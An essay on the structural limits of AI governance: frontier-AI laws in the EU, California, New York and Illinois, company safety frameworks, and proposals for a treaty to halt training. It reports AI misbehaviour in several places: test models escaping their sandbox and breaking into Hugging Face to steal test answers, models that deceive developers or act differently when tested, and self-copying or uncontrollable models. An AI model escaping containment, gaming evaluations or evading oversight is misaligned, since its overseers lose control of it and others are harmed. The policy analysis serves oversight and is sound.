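# Structural limits of AI governance: which risks laws, company policies and treaties cannot cover, and why

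## What AI governance consists of and what it means to cover a risk

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements by which governments and companies try to control how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of it is only a few years old. Governments held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California enacted the first American law aimed at the most capable models in September 2025.

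All of these rules leave some risks uncovered. Some gaps come from hurried definitions or understaffed regulators, and legislators can fix those. Others may remain however the rules are redrafted, because the AI capability a rule would have to describe does not exist yet, or because nobody outside a company can tell whether it has complied.

### Laws on frontier models

The newest laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and to frontier developers, the companies that train them. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify.

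Nobody can tell what a model can do from its design alone, so the laws use a proxy called a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single step of arithmetic. The American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, and the EU sets it at a tenth of that, 10^25. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models had passed the American threshold when Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026.

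The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It bans a few uses of AI outright, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model was trained using more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary but gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3%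 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market.

An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It is narrower than the EU's and concerns "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without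 meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of any serious event that the Act defines as a "critical safety incident". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the state regular summaries of any risk assessment they make of internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The Act bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers.

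New York and Illinois built on this model. New York first passed a harsher law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An amendment in March 2026 then cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York went beyond California in one respect, by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that no California agency received this power.

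Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which is its biggest difference from the laws it was modeled on. The comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The reporting rules for Illinois in the table come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

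| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
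| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

All three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company has its offices. On paper, they cover nearly every major frontier developer in the world.

### Company policies, testing institutes, courts and international bodies

Developers wrote their own safety policies before any law required them. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Most are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, for example once a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated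 such a framework in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. Under SB 53, a large developer in California now faces a fine for breaking its own framework, but it still chooses the thresholds.

Some companies also have internal bodies meant to restrain them. Anthropic has a trust that elects part of its board, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business.

Governments have set up AI institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their main work is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. They largely rely on developers agreeing to give them access, and neither can forbid a release.

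Liability law applies after the fact, when someone who has been harmed sues. That person usually has to prove that a defendant's carelessness or a defective product caused the harm. The EU's revised product liability rules count software as a product, with effect from 9 December 2026. California's SB 53 leaves existing liability unchanged, so a developer that meets every duty in the Act can still be held liable.

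International bodies mostly produce reports and declarations. The Bletchley summit led to further meetings in Seoul, Paris and India, and to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose expert panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but no treaty limits the capability of the models that companies or states may build.

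### The missing federal law in the United States

Most leading AI developers are American, and the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Federal lawmakers and officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes, and an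 executive order cannot void a state law by itself. The pressure may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any court had ruled.

Congress could override state AI laws, and the leading bill would do so in part. A June 2026 draft proposed a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. By November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, was instead calling for a federal minimum that would leave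 stricter state laws in force. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) does not expect the election to end the patchwork of state rules.

The federal government reviews new models by agreement with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the resulting process is classified and excludes open-weight models.

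Officials do have stronger powers, but legislators created them for other purposes. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both off for customers worldwide, and Fable 5 was not available again until 1 July.

### Four conditions for covering a risk

With so many instruments in force, it is easy to assume that a risk named in one of them is under control. Coverage takes more than a mention. A governance framework, meaning any formal set of rules for AI development or use, from a statute to a company policy, covers a risk if it meets four conditions:

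1. The rule describes the risk.
2. It binds those who could cause it.
3. It allows someone to check compliance.
4. It triggers a response in time to matter.

A rule that fails on any one of these leaves a gap, however well it does on the rest.

Aircraft certification shows that ordinary regulation can meet all four. One risk it covers is that passengers will not get out of a burning airliner in time. American rules describe this risk exactly: on any aeroplane with more than 44 passenger seats, a full load of people must be able to reach the ground within 90 seconds, using no more than half of the exits. The rules bind the right parties, because a manufacturer needs the regulator's approval of the design, and an airline may not fly an aeroplane without a certificate of airworthiness. Compliance can be checked by timing volunteers as they leave a darkened cabin, though the regulator sometimes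 accepts analysis combined with smaller tests. The response comes before anyone is in danger, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withholds approval until the design passes, and it can ground a fleet later if a fault appears.

SB 53 seems to provide weaker coverage by comparison, for example of the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The Act describes this risk well enough. It binds developers above the compute threshold, though the legislature conceded in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Compliance is harder to check, because the state receives the developer's own documents and depends on employees to speak up if those documents are wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to verify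 their claims, and argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for assessment. The response is the weakest part, because the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation but the Act does not allow the state to delay or withdraw a model.

### Structural and contingent gaps

Several of those weaknesses are fixable. California has no audit requirement, but Illinois has now written one. California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York will allow three. These gaps are contingent, meaning that better drafting, more money or more political will would close them. A gap is structural if it would remain even after competent drafters rewrote the rule and the regulator had all the staff and equipment it could use.

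The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear contingent case. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing failed to explain fully to the FAA how a piece of flight-control software worked. Certification missed the danger, although the software could have been examined. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose this kind of safety-critical information and tightened supervision of the company employees who do certification work for the FAA.

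The test holds scientific knowledge fixed, so a gap in AI governance that counts as structural today may close when someone invents a better measurement. Gaps caused by a lack of political will are harder to classify. A gap is contingent if a legislature has other priorities. But if every government refuses to act because it fears that its rivals will not, it makes more sense to call the gap structural, since new wording will not change the refusal.

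Five obstacles are the main candidates for producing structural gaps, and each undermines particular conditions of coverage.

- **Speed** makes it hard to describe a risk before it exists, and hard to respond before the harm is done.
- **Dispersal** defeats the attempt to bind those who could cause harm. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, the people able to misuse it include strangers whom no regulator can list.
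- **Unverifiable claims** defeat checking. An aeroplane does not behave better because it is in a drill, whereas some AI models can recognise a test and act differently in it.
- **Diffuse harm** is harm that many actors produce together, none of whom need break a rule. It leaves a law with nobody in particular to bind. It also escapes a description like California's, which depends on a single incident.
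- **State power** weakens both the binding and the response. A government can exempt itself, as California's definition of catastrophic risk exempts lawful federal activity, or decline to enforce a rule against a company it depends on, and it cannot easily bind a rival state.

### Three views of what to do

People who accept that these gaps exist disagree about the remedy. Some think sharper definitions, independent audits and well-staffed regulators can close most of them. Others think rules will continue to arrive late or miss their target, so governments must keep the power to stop a model's development or release. A third group thinks some harm will get past both rules and regulators, which makes it more important to strengthen society's defences and make those responsible pay for the damage.

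One person can hold parts of several views. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, for example, propose yearly audits for large developers. Their bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would leave generally applicable state law, including ordinary liability, in place.

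## The view that most gaps can be closed by better rules

People who favour better rules argue that most gaps in today's laws exist because legislators chose narrower wording than was available, so legislators can close them by adopting the wider version. Their main example is from July 2026, when models under test at one AI company broke into another company's systems and no state law clearly required a report.

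### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks without human direction, had broken into its systems. Its staff had stopped the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that the attackers were its models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. The models had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. At least one of them was more capable than any model OpenAI had released.

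Nobody was injured and the known financial loss was small, but that week KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said it was still unclear whether the models had taken customer data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI published its account of the breach voluntarily. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

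### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", so an event that doesn't meet it falls outside all three laws. The definition has four categories, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies each of them to the breach.

Three categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm on the scale of SB 53's "catastrophic risk". The July breach caused none of these harms.

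The remaining category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only when the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt about every element.

| Element | Why the breach may qualify | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
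| Deception of the developer | The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and nothing published shows that they hid what they did |
| Outside a test designed to elicit it | OpenAI was testing hacking on set tasks, and did not plan for an attack on a real company | The breach happened during an evaluation |
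| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Models that hack without direction could do far more damage | Most gains in capability have that effect, and this breach was a long way from mass casualties |

KQED reads the second element more broadly and reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. The disagreement may not matter, since the breach probably does not meet the third element anyway.

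The definition also gets the order of events wrong. Officials want reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to report only if it has already concluded that both are true. Even then, the report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary. By contrast, American aviation rules require an operator to immediately report certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

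### The wider law that California turned down

In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it could curtail innovation. The bill would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build a way to shut their models down and face clearer liability for harm, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure, and technology companies successfully lobbied to weaken it too, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

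In a July interview with KQED, Wiener still called SB 53 a strong law. By September he was saying that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047, according to Pho. Wiener claims that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and the bill's text mostly supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of several ways. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Nobody would have had to show injury or deception. OpenAI could still have argued that one small break-in did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, so coverage was likely but not certain.

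OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to tighten security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems and fears that the cost of complying would protect established developers from newcomers. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of state rules. Applying the new duties only to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would address much of this concern.

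The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, with SB 53 unchanged. Legislators did pass SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An earlier version would also have created a state commission on AI standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the signed law does not create one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

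Newsom has since moved towards the bill he vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law, and on 18 November he released their recommendations. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, independent testers would check models from training onwards, and developers would have to report more kinds of incident (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations also include a power to shut models down in an emergency. None of this is law yet, and Newsom has presented it as a blueprint for state legislation (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges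 January Action*, 2026).

This history is strong evidence that the gap in incident reporting is not inevitable. Both houses had passed a wider definition two years before the breach, but it was vetoed.

### Models used only inside the company

Europe's reporting rules have a similar weakness. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a security breach that causes small losses may not count. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). But developers report incidents only after something has gone wrong. Until then, the AI Office mostly sees a high-level description of how the developer manages risk. The developer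 must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when it puts the model on the market.

Kwon and Casper studied the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill that senators introduced in 2025. They argue that internal deployment matters because companies often run models in-house with fewer safeguards and far more access than any customer gets. A model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. They identify three gaps.

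The first gap is unclear scope. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the term. The federal bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. The EU Act probably covers internal use, but this depends on an untested chain of definitions.

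Compliance checks also rely on the product staying the same from one check to the next. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the developer has no duty to disclose if it treats each change as too small to matter. Under both the European and the American rules, the developer largely decides which changes count.

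The last gap is a lack of information. Regulators can learn about a publicly sold model from user complaints and researchers' tests, but they have no such sources for a model used only inside a company. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents has to know which company to ask and what to ask for. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data.

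Redrafting would close a good part of the gaps that Kwon and Casper call structural. A legislature could define "extensively" or require the underlying data. Other industries already give regulators early access. Inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Kwon and Casper themselves write that the information problem "is not inevitable".

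The boundary between research and use is harder to define, because a model that writes code for its successor is doing useful work and taking part in development at the same time. A law could apply to any system that does work the company relies on, but regulators would struggle to verify which systems those are. It could instead limit the total computation a model uses while running, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

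### What company frameworks promise

SB 53 fines large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so its strength depends on what those frameworks require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

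Combining the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion gives a "peer ceiling" of 54%. No company scores that high, but one that copied the best practice of each of its peers would. That makes it hard to dismiss the missing commitments as impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them.

Risk governance has the most room for improvement, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. Much of this gap concerns ordinary corporate organisation. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A law could require both without waiting for scientific advances.

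In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, so copying peers would help less. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed for this work are still being developed. If so, a law requiring companies to use them would not produce them.

The scores involve judgment, and they reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped develop the standard it used. But the finding about vague language is easy to check. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company can hardly break such a promise, so California has little to enforce. The obvious fix is a law that sets out the minimum a framework must contain.

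Leaving this to companies looks risky. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

### Proposed repairs

Arnold and Llerena would first lower the threshold for reporting. Developers would report any event likely to change what officials believe about the risks, for example because it was unexpected, revealed advanced ability in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure. Existing reports are so short that a broad trigger would add little work. Legislators could keep narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures.

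They also want agencies to have rulemaking power, so that officials can update definitions without a new statute. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law requires the state to review its terms every year, but substantial changes still require legislation. New York's new office is better placed to make such updates.

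Another proposal is to have developers report on unreleased models on a fixed schedule. Officials would then know which models a company has before any launch, and the company would have no incentive to rush an assessment to meet a release date. The law would also have to set a minimum standard for the assessments, because a developer that must disclose whatever risks it finds has a reason not to look very hard.

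Officials also need investigative powers, because a reporting form cannot cover every question. After the July breach, outsiders wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators demand such details after a serious event. They would also relax the limits that some state laws place on sharing what companies disclose about internal use, because the federal government is usually better able to act on a threat to national security.

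State-approved private verifiers, like those in SB 813, could supply expertise that a public agency cannot easily hire. Under the bill, verifiers may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fees cannot depend on the result, and the state must set procedures for suspending verifiers with conflicts of interest. Staying independent may still be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A verifier's findings also depend on how much of a company's systems it can see.

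### Hype, and rules that fit the last incident

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) thinks that the OpenAI breach is pushing legislators towards the wrong rules. OpenAI described models so capable that they escaped, a flattering story for a company about to sell shares to the public. Klonick sees a more ordinary failure, in which the company switched off its safeguards and set up its test environment badly. She argues that OpenAI's version makes a "kill switch" look like the natural answer. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress unveiled a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick warns that a poor choice would be hard to reverse, and compares it to the cookie notices that still clutter websites.

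This is mainly an argument about which rules to write. Klonick's list includes mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to third parties, and Arnold and Llerena would welcome much of it. Reporting rules are also useful whichever account of the July escape is right, because the missing facts about the test environment would help settle the dispute. Klonick may be too quick to blame carelessness. Anthropic and Meta had similar escapes, which suggests a problem beyond one badly run test, though all three companies could have been careless.

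Rules written after an incident also tend to fit that incident too closely. OpenAI's proposed amendment, as The Next Web reports it, would cover behaviour that could let a model get past another organisation's security and expose its private data. That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. The amendment would not cover a model that sabotaged research inside OpenAI, or one that copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anything. If either happened, legislators would need another amendment.

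Arnold and Llerena's wider trigger is the best reply, because it does not depend on the form an incident takes. Its drawback is that a developer would have some freedom to decide what counts as unexpected, but an agency with rulemaking power could narrow that freedom by publishing examples. No trigger helps if the developer fails to notice the event. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Compulsory monitoring during training and testing, which OpenAI proposed, would address this problem directly.

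For decades, aviation regulators have rewritten their rules after accidents, and flying has become much safer. That approach works when each accident is limited and leaves evidence for investigators to study. Stelling and colleagues caution that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. For those harms, a legislature would have to choose between acting before anyone understands the risk and waiting until it may be too late, a choice known as the evidence dilemma.

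## The view that governments must keep the power to stop development

Rewriting the rules after each failure works only if someone can still act afterwards. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue that this condition would not hold for the most dangerous models. They say no government could be sure of containing such a model once a developer had trained it, so governments must be able to prevent the training.

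They mainly fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their claim about containment is separate from that fear, and it matters just as much to someone who worries mainly about terrorists misusing a model.

### The stopping powers that exist now

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and no American statute specifies who may order a halt or on what evidence. The government therefore had to base its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on export controls. It cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The order barred only foreign nationals, but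 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute.

Congress could close this part of the gap by writing that statute. But Perez focuses mostly on halting systems that are already running, and MIRI's researchers think that may be too late.

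### Why training is easier to prevent than use

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop another model that could.
- Someone could modify it to cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it to help develop such a model.

The definition is deliberately broad. It includes a model that would never hurt anyone itself but is good enough at AI research to speed up the development of one that would.

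Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), which fill a large data centre that is hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few GPUs. A government trying to prevent training can therefore watch a limited number of large sites, but to contain a trained model it would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

A developer that deleted its model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

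The June episode suggests that governments can contain some models. Anthropic obeyed the order, and customers lost access. But the weights stayed on the company's servers, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. The order would not have stopped someone from running a stolen copy, or a developer from continuing to use the model in secret. Barnett's claim is strongest for weights that have leaked or been published, and for companies and states that refuse to cooperate.

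### A treaty to limit training

Barnett has in mind a scheme from MIRI colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty built around limits on training computation.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOPs | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPs | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
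| Above 10^24 FLOPs | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American states' threshold. It would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods keep getting more out of each operation. People could keep running older models that exceed the limit, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

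To enforce these limits, governments would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower limit but would struggle to reach the level at which training is banned.

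A ceiling on computation fails if researchers learn to build more capable models with less of it. The treaty would therefore restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

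The United States and China would run the agreement at first, each with a veto. Members could impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, and sketch a gradual route that starts with sharing information.

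### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 ways such a regime could become unworkable by the time governments wanted it. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new chip production | Owners subvert the monitoring of chips |
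| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues; new approaches need less training computation | Developers can train across scattered small clusters; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model able to run without human help gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a US–China war, block cooperation | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters or punishes violations |

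The five entries in the first column all arise because knowledge and software are easy to copy and hard to recall. Researchers cannot unlearn an efficient training method. A model that can copy itself to new servers may be harder still to recall. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered measures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses to shut down such a model, though even those might fail.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he does not estimate how likely each pathway is. His map of how the pathways interact is more useful. In it, eight of the other 14 can lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, so a reversible failure can have an irreversible result. For example, if a state refuses inspections for two years and then allows them, any model it trained in the meantime will still exist.

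The gap is unusual because it could change from contingent to structural. Governments can still build the means to stop a training run if they choose to, but if Barnett is right, they will lose that option once someone trains a dangerous enough model.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers may soon train a catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce it.
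2. Once it exists, governments cannot reliably contain it.
3. They can still prevent its training, because that takes thousands of traceable chips.
4. This ability is eroding, in some respects permanently.
5. The harm would be bad enough to justify the cost of keeping the ability.

Governments should therefore act now to make sure they can stop training later.

The first four premises are empirical. The fifth is a value judgement, although it also depends on how likely the harm is. The third has the best support. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. For the fourth premise, the direction of change is clear, but nobody knows how much erosion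 is too much.

Calling for a halt requires a further premise, that continuing is worse than stopping. Scher and colleagues accept it and would halt for decades if necessary. Miotti (2026) also accepts it in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and does not want governments to wait for another warning shot. A bill from Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Barnett's paper argues only for keeping the option to halt.

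### How near such models are

The first premise is the most disputed. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. It also points out that people called for a pause in 2023 and the disasters they feared have not happened.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude sped the code up 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers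 had closed 23% in about a week. Humans still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic thinks the trend could stall but does not expect it to.

These findings make the premise more plausible, but they also raise a problem for Barnett's plan. The plan lets people keep running today's models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous yet. Scher and colleagues made a similar assumption about the models of August 2025, which did not obviously speed up AI research. By mid-2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. Barnett's definition covers any model that "substantially" helps to develop a dangerous successor, but he doesn't specify how much help counts as substantial. If current models already qualify,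 preventing training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to monitor use, which is harder.

### What a halt would cost

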